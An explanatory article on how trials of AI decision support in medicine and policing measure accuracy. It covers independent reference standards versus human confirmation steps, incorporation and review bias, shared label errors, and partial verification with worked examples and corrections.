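# Independent reference standards and human confirmation before action in trials of AI decision support

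## What a trial of AI decision support measures

AI decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a person makes or must approve. For example, a program marks a scan as suspicious, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient in. A facial recognition system proposes a match, and a police officer decides whether to stop someone. A trial of such a system should show how often its output is right and what happens when people act on it. Two parts of a trial affect what it can show. The reference standard, or ground truth, is the method that establishes the right answer for each case. The confirmation step requires a person to approve the AI's output before anyone acts on it. People confuse the two because both often consist of an expert looking at a case.

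In November 2024, for example, a hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, began a clinical trial of PANDA, an AI that searches routine CT scans for pancreatic cancer. The disease has a five-year survival rate of around 10%, largely because doctors rarely find it early. *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a 2026 New York Times report by Wang, describes one patient, a retired bricklayer who had come in for a diabetes checkup. PANDA flagged his scan. Three days after the checkup, Zhu Kelei, the head of the pancreatic department, called him back, found an early tumour and removed it.

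The AI and the doctor agreed about this patient, and they were right. One correct flag does not show how often PANDA's flags are correct, because a doctor can also agree with a wrong one, and it does not account for patients whose tumours PANDA missed. The hospital's totals help only a little. According to Wang, PANDA had analysed more than 180,000 scans and issued alerts on about 1,400. Doctors decided that about 300 of those needed follow-up, and the tool helped them find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. So roughly one alert in five led to follow-up, and fewer than one in fifty to the discovery of a pancreatic cancer. Which of these is the success rate depends on what a flag should detect. Nobody can work out from these figures what share of the cancers PANDA found, because they do not include a count of cancers among the scans it did not flag.

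### The right answer and the second opinion

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medical testing, which has dealt with it for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. The standard must sort all subjects into those with the condition and those without, and it must not use the result of the test being evaluated. It can combine several tests, in which case the rule for combining their results is part of the standard. For infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, for example, it can combine a culture, a tissue examination and a chemical test.

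The "best available" reference standard can still be wrong. In *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) reserve the term "gold standard" for an error-free reference standard, which few conditions have.

When a new test is compared only with another fallible method, such as an ordinary doctor's reading, the FDA asks developers to avoid the language of accuracy and report "percent agreement" instead. The arithmetic is the same, but agreement doesn't establish accuracy because both methods can be wrong. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. A new test will often disagree with the old method whether it is better or worse, and no statistical technique can determine which it is from the disagreements alone.

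The Ningbo doctors decided that about 1,100 of the 1,400 alerts needed no follow-up. Most of these were probably false alarms; Zhu says that PANDA sometimes highlights pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. But a few could have been early tumours too faint for a doctor to recognise, which are the cases that would make such a tool worth having. A record of approvals and dismissals doesn't show which alerts were false alarms and which were missed tumours. Finding out requires a further check, such as a more detailed scan, a tissue sample or a year of follow-up.

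### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Suppose an AI examines 10,000 cases, of which 200 have the condition it looks for. It flags 80% of the cases with the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the cases without it unflagged (its specificity). The results fall into four groups.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the case | 160 | 490 | 650 |
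| AI does not flag the case | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The AI finds 160 of the 200 cases and misses 40. It correctly clears 9,310 of the 9,800 without the condition and raises 490 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

Most flags are wrong because the cases without the condition outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the 200 cases with it. The AI's output is still informative. A case has a 2% chance of having the condition before the AI assesses it, about 25% after a flag, and about 0.4% after no flag. That may be very good for an inexpensive first screen, but a flag alone would be far too weak a basis for surgery or an arrest.

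Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 cases had it, the same AI would raise 1,600 correct flags and 400 false alarms, so 80% of its flags would be right. This is largely why, as Wang notes, scientists outside China who work on early detection of pancreatic cancer tend to concentrate on high-risk groups. A change in prevalence does not automatically change sensitivity or specificity, but they can vary too. Cohen and colleagues stress that a test's accuracy typically varies with the setting, the patients and the tests they have already had. A figure from one hospital may therefore not hold at another.

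A single overall score hides most of this. The AI in the example is right in 9,470 of 10,000 cases, or 94.7%, but a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%. Overall agreement can also be high when performance on one of the two groups is very poor, which is why the FDA discourages using it on its own.

All these figures are also estimates, and the rarer the condition, the rougher the estimate of sensitivity. In an FDA example, 51 of 220 people have the condition and the test finds 44 of them, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. Specificity, calculated from the 169 people without the condition, has a much narrower interval, from 96.7% to 99.9%. The same method applied to the 10,000 cases gives an interval for sensitivity of about 74% to 85%, because only 200 of those cases have the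 condition. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not correct a reference standard that was systematically wrong.

The AI's output determines which row of the table a case goes into, but only the reference standard can determine the column. Without a reference standard, we would know only that the AI flagged 650 cases and did not flag the other 9,350, and we could not calculate any of the percentages above.

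### The AI, the person using it and the people affected

Sensitivity and specificity, as calculated here, describe the AI alone. A hospital or a police force also needs to know how accurate its staff are when they use the AI, and whether the people affected are better or worse off. Good results on one of these three measures do not guarantee good results on the next. The DECIDE-AI statement, published as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation* (2022), starts from the observation that a growing number of systems perform well on stored data, but few have shown a real benefit to patients.

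In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. This is the most direct way to observe the AI alone under working conditions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. The clinical team treated the infants as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit, recorded its predictions and later collected the decisions on surgery. These decisions, which the clinicians had made without seeing the predictions, served as the right answers.

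Sometimes the right answer is an event that anyone can look up. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run in which a model predicted, at admission, how long each child would stay in hospital. The researchers stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared them with the actual stays.

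Hiding the AI's output does not by itself produce a reference standard. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of these trials. The great majority reported technical performance measures, but far fewer reported checking the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness.

The second quantity also depends on the person who sees the output, who may reject a false alarm, accept it, or overrule the AI when it was right. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon whom Wang interviewed, said that some of the tumours PANDA caught in an earlier study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists without any AI. She thought the tool might help trainees more than experienced specialists, and could be a valuable backstop where specialists are scarce. The same AI with the same sensitivity could therefore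 add a lot in one hospital and almost nothing in another. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends that studies of radiotherapy outcomes record how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, rather than wait until researchers have established how well the model predicts.

The third quantity is what happens to patients. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should start from the outcomes they want for patients and work backwards, treating an AI system like any other intervention meant to improve them. The Ningbo case shows that a correct flag may not benefit the patient. According to Wang, the hospital did not have enough staff to contact every patient who needed follow-up, and Zhu expects that some patients will refuse to come in because they suspect the hospital of wanting their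 money. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, warned that false alarms may also have put hundreds of healthy people through the fear of a cancer diagnosis and unnecessary, possibly invasive tests.

Zhu told Wang that one can "100% say" that AI saved the lives of patients whose cancers it helped to find. He may be right about some of them, but this is a claim about the third quantity, and a list of detected tumours is not enough to establish it. That requires a comparison with what would have happened to similar patients without the AI, including those whose doctors would have found the tumour a little later anyway.

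### Measuring errors and stopping them

The confirmation step affects the second and third quantities, because it changes what people do with the AI's output and so what happens to those affected. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains that US law does not regulate decision support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that its purpose includes letting a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. (Software that analyses medical images, as PANDA does, fails another condition and remains a device.) Several of the FDA's examples describe outputs that a professional should review, revise and finalise. Such review may well help a doctor reject a bad recommendation, but it does not establish how many bad recommendations the software makes.

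Suppose a reviewer must approve each flag in the 10,000 cases before anyone acts on it. A perfect reviewer would reject all 490 false alarms, so nobody would act on them. An exhausted reviewer who approves everything would leave 490 people facing the consequences of a false alarm. With either reviewer, the AI's specificity is 95% and a quarter of its flags are correct.

Suppose the trial's organisers have no reference standard and count every approved flag as correct. They would correctly count 160 of the 650 flags as right with the perfect reviewer, but would count all 650 as right with the exhausted one. Worse checking would make the AI look better, and the organisers could not tell which reviewer they had. Neither reviewer would reveal the 40 missed cases, because reviewers are only required to approve flags and the AI raised none for those cases.

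A reference standard, in turn, does not protect patients by itself. In a silent trial, the right answer may arrive months after the case, when the patient has already had surgery or gone home. It can show that the AI missed 40 people, but it helps those 40 only if someone acts on it in time. A hospital can also have a reference standard without a confirmation step, as it may in a silent trial, where no action follows from the AI's output. For a system in everyday use, it may require a signature on every recommendation but have no reference standard.

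The same specialist can contribute to the reference standard and also confirm the AI's results. A radiologist who reads a scan without knowing the AI's result, under a procedure fixed in advance, can contribute to the reference standard. If the same radiologist opens a scan that the AI flagged and clicks "approve", that is confirmation, and the trial should record it as a joint result of the radiologist and the AI.

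## Reference standards influenced by the AI or sharing its errors

The FDA's definition rules out any reference standard that uses the result of the test under evaluation. A trial of AI decision support can break this rule by making the AI's output one of the criteria for the right answer or, less visibly, by letting the experts who decide the right answer see the AI's output first. A related problem can arise even when the experts never see the output, because the trial may score the AI against labels that contain the same mistakes as the labels it learned from. All three problems tend to make the AI look more accurate than it is.

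### Output that becomes part of the answer

Incorporation bias is the distortion that arises when the AI's output forms part of the reference standard used to judge it. Medical researchers knew of the problem long before AI. Catalog of Bias, an online reference work on research methods, gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Some studies of its accuracy included the PSA result among the criteria for deciding who had cancer. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe a similar problem in a study of troponin T, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The study, which was mainly about a different marker, reported how well troponin T predicted major cardiac events, including heart attacks defined by a raised troponin T. A test will rarely miss a condition that its own positive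 result defines, so its sensitivity and specificity are both overestimated.

With AI, the circularity often arises through a doctor, which makes it easier to overlook. A trial may treat the doctor's final diagnosis as the right answer even though the doctor read the AI's output before making it. Kohn and colleagues point out that this kind of study instead measures how well the test predicts what the doctor will diagnose.

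### Experts who see the output first

Kohn and colleagues also use the term incorporation bias when a panel of experts sets the reference standard while knowing the test's result, which is more narrowly called review bias. In the previous section's example, 200 of the 10,000 cases have the condition, and the AI makes 530 errors (490 false alarms and 40 misses). Suppose the panel would get every case right on its own, but it sees the AI's output first and adopts half of the errors of each kind. It then records the condition in 245 people who don't have it and overlooks it in 20 who do.

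| | Panel records condition present | Panel records condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the case | 405 | 245 | 650 |
| AI does not flag the case | 20 | 9,330 | 9,350 |
| Total | 425 | 9,575 | 10,000 |

The AI's measured sensitivity is now 405 out of 425, or about 95%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. Its measured positive predictive value rises from 25% to 62%. The condition also appears to affect 425 people, more than twice the true number, so someone with a separate estimate of how common it is might notice the error.

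The panel in this example is still right in more than 97% of cases. Its 265 errors distort the results so much because every one of them matches the AI's answer.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) at MIT measured how AI suggestions affect a reference standard. They asked 410 online workers to assign themes to excerpts from recorded community conversations. For 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, some workers labelled the text unaided and others first saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A majority vote among five workers served as the right answer. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions.

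The suggestions also made the workers agree more with each other. Five unaided workers unanimously endorsed only 8% of GPT-4's themes, but the share rose to 38% when the screen highlighted those themes in advance. Researchers often treat agreement among judges as a sign that a reference standard is reliable, but judges who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because of it. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so the size of the effect may not carry over to specialists such as radiologists reading scans. But specialists can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation in place of one's own judgement.

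In a field study of oral cancer screening, the specialists who judged the images knew the AI's output. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, tested an AI that sorts lesions in photographs of the mouth into green (no action), yellow (follow-up) and red (referral to a specialist). In the second half of 2025, trained non-specialists in eastern Taiwan photographed the mouths of 602 people. Three oral and maxillofacial specialists judged the 4,283 usable images separately, then met to settle their disagreements.

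The AI marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the AI had not marked red, two of which it had not detected. The AI's sensitivity was therefore 12 out of 16, or 75%, and its positive predictive value was about 18%.

The specialists rejected 56 of the 68 red flags and disagreed among themselves about 112 lesions before their meeting. Liu and colleagues take these disagreements, together with the four missed lesions, as a sign that the review went beyond what the AI had flagged. That seems fair, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's misses the specialists overlooked. In the worked example, the panel finds half of them. If the same were true here, another four high-risk lesions would have gone unrecorded, and the true sensitivity would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. The low positive predictive value is more reliable,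 because knowledge of the AI's output would normally push it up. Blinded specialists would probably not have confirmed more of the red flags.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have overstated the agreement between the AI and the experts. They explain that the design reflected how the screening programme works, and that taking tissue samples from everyone would have been neither feasible nor ethical. However, hiding the colours from the reviewers would not have required tissue samples.

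Readers of other studies often cannot tell whether the experts knew the AI's output. Under the reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should state this. Only 14 of the 34 studies in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* reported that the reference standard was set without knowledge of the AI's output.

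### Errors inherited from the same labels

Blinding the experts does not help if the AI has already learned their mistakes. If the people who labelled the training images regularly overlooked small lesions, the AI learns to treat such lesions as normal. If the same people also label the test images, the trial counts the AI as correct when it misses a small lesion and counts a false alarm when the AI finds one. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) explain in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, a study of knee X-rays, that anyone who works with the AI is scored the same way.

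*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put the same labelling errors into the training data and the data used to check the models. The models appeared to perform well even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

Error rates of this order may not be unusual in public data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 chest X-rays from each of two public collections. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The sample contained equal numbers of images from six diagnostic classes, so this is not the error rate of the full collections, and the radiologists sometimes disagreed with each other. Still, an AI that reproduced such labels perfectly probably would not identify disease reliably.

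The AI and the reference standard can also share an error because both rely on the same image. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 studies, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI analysed. In one other, they could not determine the source of the reference standard.

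Ordinary dental X-rays often miss this disease. In a study of human cadavers, where researchers could examine the tissue itself, a single digital X-ray had a sensitivity of 27%, compared with 89% for cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan. A dentist and an AI that both work from the X-ray will therefore miss many of the same lesions, and the trial will count those shared misses as correct.

Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that an AI with a reported sensitivity of 90% would find only about 26% of the lesions that exist if dentists see 27% of them on the X-rays and the AI does no better than the dentists' labels. They present this as a scenario, not a correction, because an AI might pick up traces that dentists overlook.

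They also compare two evaluations of one family of commercial products. Sensitivity was 92.3% when the reference standard was two people reading the same X-rays, but 47.9% when it was specialists reading cone-beam CT scans without knowing the AI's results. The two studies differed in size, patients and design, so the choice of standard may not explain the whole gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary found no statement in any of the 44 studies that the AI's output had contributed to the labels, so hiding the output from the readers would not have helped. An AI that reads X-rays needs to be tested against a standard with information that the X-ray lacks, such as a three-dimensional scan or a tissue sample. A reading of the same X-ray can support only the more modest claim that the AI marks what a dentist would mark on that image.

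### Independent errors and shared errors

A reference standard can be wrong without favouring the AI. Suppose the standard makes errors, but it is no more likely to err on the cases that the AI gets wrong than on comparable cases that the AI gets right. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula for the sensitivity that a trial would then report:

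apparent sensitivity = [D × S × s + N × (1 − T) × (1 − t)] ÷ [D × S + N × (1 − T)]

Here D and N are the numbers of people with and without the condition, S and T are the sensitivity and specificity of the standard, and s and t are those of the AI. The denominator is the number of people the standard labels as having the condition, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the number of those people the AI flags.

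A seemingly good standard might have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Among the 10,000 cases, it correctly identifies 180 of the 200 people with the condition, but it also wrongly labels 196 of the 9,800 without it as having it. The AI flags 80% of the 180, which is 144 people, but only 5% of the 196, or about 10, because they don't have the condition. The AI's measured sensitivity is therefore about 154 out of 376, or 41%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

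More than half of the people this standard labels as ill are healthy, and the trial counts the AI's correct answers about them as misses. The problem shrinks as the condition becomes more common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people had it, the same standard would put the AI's sensitivity at about 74%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) likewise found that the direction and size of the distortion in a range of accuracy measures vary with prevalence and with the kind of errors in the standard.

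Suppose instead that the standard and the AI are each as accurate as before, but the AI shares every error the standard makes. The 20 ill people whom the standard misses are then all among the AI's 40 misses, and the standard's 196 false positives are all among the AI's 490. The AI flags 356 of the 376 people whom the standard labels as ill, so its apparent sensitivity is 95%.

| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent positive predictive value | People recorded with the condition |
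|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80% | 95% | 25% | 200 |
| Panel adopts the AI's answer in half of its errors | 95% | 97% | 62% | 425 |
| 90% sensitive, 98% specific, independent errors | 41% | 95% | 24% | 376 |
| 90% sensitive, 98% specific, all errors shared with the AI | 95% | 97% | 55% | 376 |

Reference standard errors that are independent of the AI's errors usually make a useful AI look less accurate than it is, while shared errors make it look more accurate. One exception is that an independent standard with no false positives leaves the measured sensitivity unchanged. Independence and correctness are therefore separate requirements, and knowing how often the standard is right does not tell us whether it will overstate or understate the AI's accuracy.

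Errors can overlap without any influence or shared training, because some cases are hard for every method. Kohn and colleagues consider this more common than independent errors. One of their examples comes from 212 patients with bouts of severe coughing, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. The traditional standard, a bacterial culture, detected only eight. Measured against the culture alone, the genetic test detected five of eight, a sensitivity of 62.5%. The genetic test was more likely to miss infections that the culture also missed, so using the culture as the standard excluded cases that would have lowered the test's measured sensitivity.

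If the errors are independent and the standard's accuracy is known, a researcher can use Sherwin's equations to work back from the apparent 41% to the true 80%. The same correction applied to the last row of the table gives a sensitivity of 195%, which is clearly impossible, but a smaller overlap between the errors could produce a believable but false figure. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test and the standard depended on each other.

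Conversely, the reference answers can be right but not independent of the AI, as happens with programs that suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. Some of these programs rank diseases by how well a patient's symptoms match those listed in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public database that cites a source for each entry. Researchers often test the programs on patients from published case reports, using the published diagnosis as the right answer. But the database's curators read the same reports, and once they have added a report's symptoms to the database, the program compares the patient with a list that includes that patient's own symptoms.

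Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, followed 6,503 cases through six releases of the database, from October 2021 to June 2026, to see when each case report entered it. They then tested 991 of the cases on the last release before the report was entered and the first release after. Their measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right disease comes first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. The main program scored 0.26 on the earlier release and 0.84 on the later one. When the researchers removed every entry that cited the report from the later release, the score fell to 0.05.

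General growth of the database does not explain the jump, because adding unrelated papers from the same period in a control test contributed only 0.002. The figure of 0.05 is probably too low as an estimate of how the program would do with a new patient, since the removal also deleted facts that other papers supported. When the researchers limited the comparison to entries that rested on the case report alone, the report's effect was about 0.37, smaller than in the main analysis but still large. A score of 0.84 on patients already in the database is weak evidence of how the program would do with patients nobody has yet described, though doctors today should still use the complete database.

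### The effect on a body of evidence

Combining several studies that share this weakness does not remove it. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI that assists doctors in remote consultations, covering about 102,900 consultations or test scenarios. One American study of virtual primary care accounted for 102,059 of them.

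In that study, an AI questioned the patient and gave the doctor a list of possible diagnoses. The doctor's final diagnosis was on the list in 84.2% of consultations. Because the doctors could see the list before they decided, Ba Srada and colleagues call this figure concordance rather than accuracy. It could be high because the AI was good, because the doctors chose from what it offered, or both. They rate the certainty of the study's evidence as low for concordance and very low for accuracy. So about 99% of the consultations in the review provide very little evidence of how often the AI was right, and more consultations of the same kind would not help.

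The smaller studies fill only part of the gap. In a study of 461 urgent-care visits, outside reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. But the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence. A comparison of AI and physician responses in 50 consultations had no standard of correctness. The most credible comparison, according to the review, was a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their diagnostic reasoning scores by two percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8).

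Ba Srada and colleagues conclude that the certainty of the evidence is low for diagnostic performance and very low for referrals and testing. The reasons include non-independent reference standards, small samples and simulated consultations. A single reviewer selected and rated the studies, so some individual ratings are open to dispute. With certainty this low, the studies cannot settle whether the AI performed well or badly.

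### Whether the experts should see everything

Hiding the AI's findings from the panel that sets the reference standard can introduce errors, because an AI sometimes notices what experts overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project in which people and a language model labelled short texts in several languages, the model correctly identified examples that the human annotators had missed. A panel that never sees such findings may repeat its own mistakes, and the trial will then count some of the AI's correct findings as false alarms.

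It makes sense to show doctors the AI's output when they are caring for a patient, because they should consider any useful warning. But when a panel sees that output while setting the reference standard, its agreement with the AI becomes hard to interpret. An expert may change a diagnosis because the AI pointed to a real tumour, or because a confident output made a harmless shadow look suspicious, and both changes are recorded as agreement. The panel's answers may well improve overall, but nobody can tell from them how much of the agreement came from the AI being correct.

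The experts can still see almost all the other information about the patient. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which two cardiologists decided which breathless patients had acute heart failure. They saw the medical history, the chest X-ray and later tests, but not the result of BNP, the blood test on trial. Their diagnosis was therefore independent of the blood test but not of the X-ray. The study also reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Because the cardiologists had used the X-ray to make the diagnosis, this showed only that they had given heart size a lot of weight.

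People can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. Ba Srada and colleagues recommend that trials keep four things separate: the AI's recommendation, the clinician's unaided decision, the clinician's decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, and a diagnosis reached independently by experts. The clinician can then use the AI's warning to treat the patient, while researchers score the AI against the experts' diagnosis, which its output did not influence.

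## Checking only some of the cases

Even an accurate reference standard that is independent of the AI can give a misleading result if a trial applies it to only some cases. This is called partial verification, and the cases checked are usually the ones the AI flagged.

### Why unflagged cases go unchecked

In everyday use, a patient whose scan PANDA does not flag normally goes home without further tests. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe several reasons why patients may not get a definitive check. A doctor who wants to confirm a cancer with a tissue sample has nowhere to put the needle if the scan shows nothing suspicious. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels that can reveal clots in the lungs, is invasive and can cause serious complications, so doctors consider it unethical for patients who are unlikely to have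 a clot. Some people also drop out. In one study of prostate cancer tests, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for the definitive check, but 54 of them never had it, for unknown reasons.

If staff check all 650 flags in the running example and none of the 9,350 other cases, they can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. Their records would look the same if the AI had missed nobody (a sensitivity of 100%), 40 people (80%) or 640 people (20%). Specificity, however, would be about 95% in all three situations, because even 640 missed people would be a small part of the 9,350.

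Kotan and Evren (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, report a sensitivity of 100% based on a selection of this kind. At a hospital in Turkey, they gave ChatGPT ultrasound images of 1,009 thyroid nodules (lumps in a gland in the neck) and asked it to grade how suspicious each one was. All the patients were already having a needle biopsy, which collects a few cells, but the reference standard for cancer was an examination of the nodule after surgery, and only 73 patients had surgery. Forty-eight of those nodules were malignant, and ChatGPT had rated all 48 as high risk.

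ChatGPT rated 782 nodules as low risk, and surgeons removed only 18 of them, all benign. The needle biopsies suggest that nearly all of the other 764 were benign too, but if even 1% were cancers, ChatGPT missed about eight. Under the usual size thresholds, ChatGPT's ratings would have led to 524 fewer biopsies than the radiologists'. Whether doctors could safely have skipped those biopsies depends largely on the nodules that surgeons did not remove. Kotan and Evren warn that the 100% applies only to the patients who had surgery. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* (2026), a review of tests for nodules with unclear biopsy results, found that this problem, partial verification, was the most frequent source of bias.

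Some laboratories do the reverse. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) describes evaluations in which researchers, to save money, run a confirmatory stain only on the negative tissue slides and assume the positive ones are correct. In the running example, this would reveal the 40 misses but count all 650 flags as correct. The sensitivity would appear to be 650 out of 690, or 94%, and nobody could estimate the specificity because the false alarms would go undetected.

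Comparing the sensitivity of two methods is easier than measuring the sensitivity of either one. If both methods assess the same cases and someone checks every case that either one flags, the ratio of their sensitivities can be calculated even though the individual sensitivities can't. An AI that finds 160 people with the condition is a third more sensitive than a radiologist who finds 120, however many people both missed.

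Research on breast screening relies heavily on comparisons like this. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about 1.03 million examinations. Screening with AI detected about as many cancers as conventional reading by radiologists (a ratio of 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). But most of the studies simulated the AI's role on past screening records. A woman whom only the AI would have flagged had not been called back at the time, so her cancer would count only if it surfaced later and the researchers looked for it. Seven studies linked women with negative results to a cancer registry, while six counted only the cancers found at screening. Sossavi and colleagues call verification bias the main limitation, but their counts are not entirely consistent, because elsewhere they write that 11 of the 13 studies included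 cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

### Checking a random share of the rest

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases too. Suppose the organisers check all 650 flagged cases and a random 10% of the 9,350 unflagged ones. On average, the 935 extra checks will reveal 4 of the 40 misses.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Cases checked | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
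| AI flags the case | 160 | 490 | 650 | 650 |
| AI does not flag the case | 4 | 931 | 935 | 9,350 |

Calculating accuracy from only the checked cases gives misleading results, because those cases include every flag but only a tenth of the other cases. Sensitivity would be 160 out of 164, or 98%, and specificity 931 out of 1,421, or 66%, and both figures would be wrong. The condition would also appear to affect 10% of people instead of 2%. A better reference standard does not correct this. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) reports simulations in which partial verification distorted the accuracy estimates even when the standard made no errors.

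Each unflagged case in the sample stands for ten, so the organisers should multiply that row by ten. This gives 40 misses and 9,310 correctly cleared cases, and restores the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%. Statisticians call this the Begg–Greenes correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1983. In general form:

sensitivity = (F × p) ÷ (F × p + U × q)

specificity = U × (1 − q) ÷ [U × (1 − q) + F × (1 − p)]

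F and U are the total numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. The share of checked cases that have the condition is p among flagged cases (here 160/650) and q among unflagged cases (here 4/935).

The formula also works when staff check only some of the flags. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these patients have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Calculated from the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After correction, sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so the scan misses over 40% of cancers but raises few false alarms.

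### Who chooses the cases to check

The correction assumes that the choice of cases to check depends only on information that the trial has recorded and that the calculation uses. In the simplest version, that information is whether the AI flagged the case. The unflagged cases that staff check must then be as likely to have the condition as the unflagged cases they don't check.

Random selection makes this true by design, but clinical judgement usually does not. Suppose doctors choose the 935 unflagged patients themselves, picking those who look unwell. They might find 12 of the 40 misses instead of 4. Multiplying by ten then gives 120 misses, and the corrected sensitivity falls to 57%. This way of choosing serves patients better than a random draw, but it makes the AI look much worse than it is. To interpret second reviews of an AI's decisions, such as those in Utah's pilot of AI prescription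 renewals, readers therefore need to know how the reviewers chose the cases.

If the trial recorded what made the doctors suspicious, researchers can adjust for it. For example, they can apply the correction separately to patients with and without a given symptom, or use a more flexible method, multiple imputation. Multiple imputation fills in each missing reference result several times with plausible values, based on the data recorded for that patient and similar ones. The researchers then analyse each completed dataset and combine the estimates, so that the final confidence interval reflects the uncertainty about the missing results.

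Neither method can allow for a reason that nobody wrote down. De Groot and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the data whether such reasons exist, because the relevant information is missing by definition. They recommend reporting how many cases went unchecked and how those cases differed from the others. Their advice applies to random samples as well. If the organisers select 935 people and a third decline the check, those who accept may differ from the rest.

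### Few misses and wide uncertainty

A random sample gives the right answer on average, but any one sample may be far off. The estimate of 40 misses in the running example is based on just 4 misses found among 935 sampled cases. That result is compatible with about 11 to 102 misses among all 9,350 cases, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 94%. Doubling the sample to 1,870 cases, with 8 misses found, would narrow the range only to about 67% to 90%.

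If the organisers check only 1% of the unflagged cases, or 94 people, no possible result will give a corrected sensitivity close to the true figure of 80%. There is about a two in three chance that they will find no misses, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 100%. If they find one miss, it stands for about 100, and the corrected sensitivity drops to 62%.

Cronin and Vickers found published results that were just as fragile. One study of a test for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no disease in anyone with a negative test. A single missed case would have cut the corrected sensitivity to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, and a few more or fewer would hardly have changed its result.

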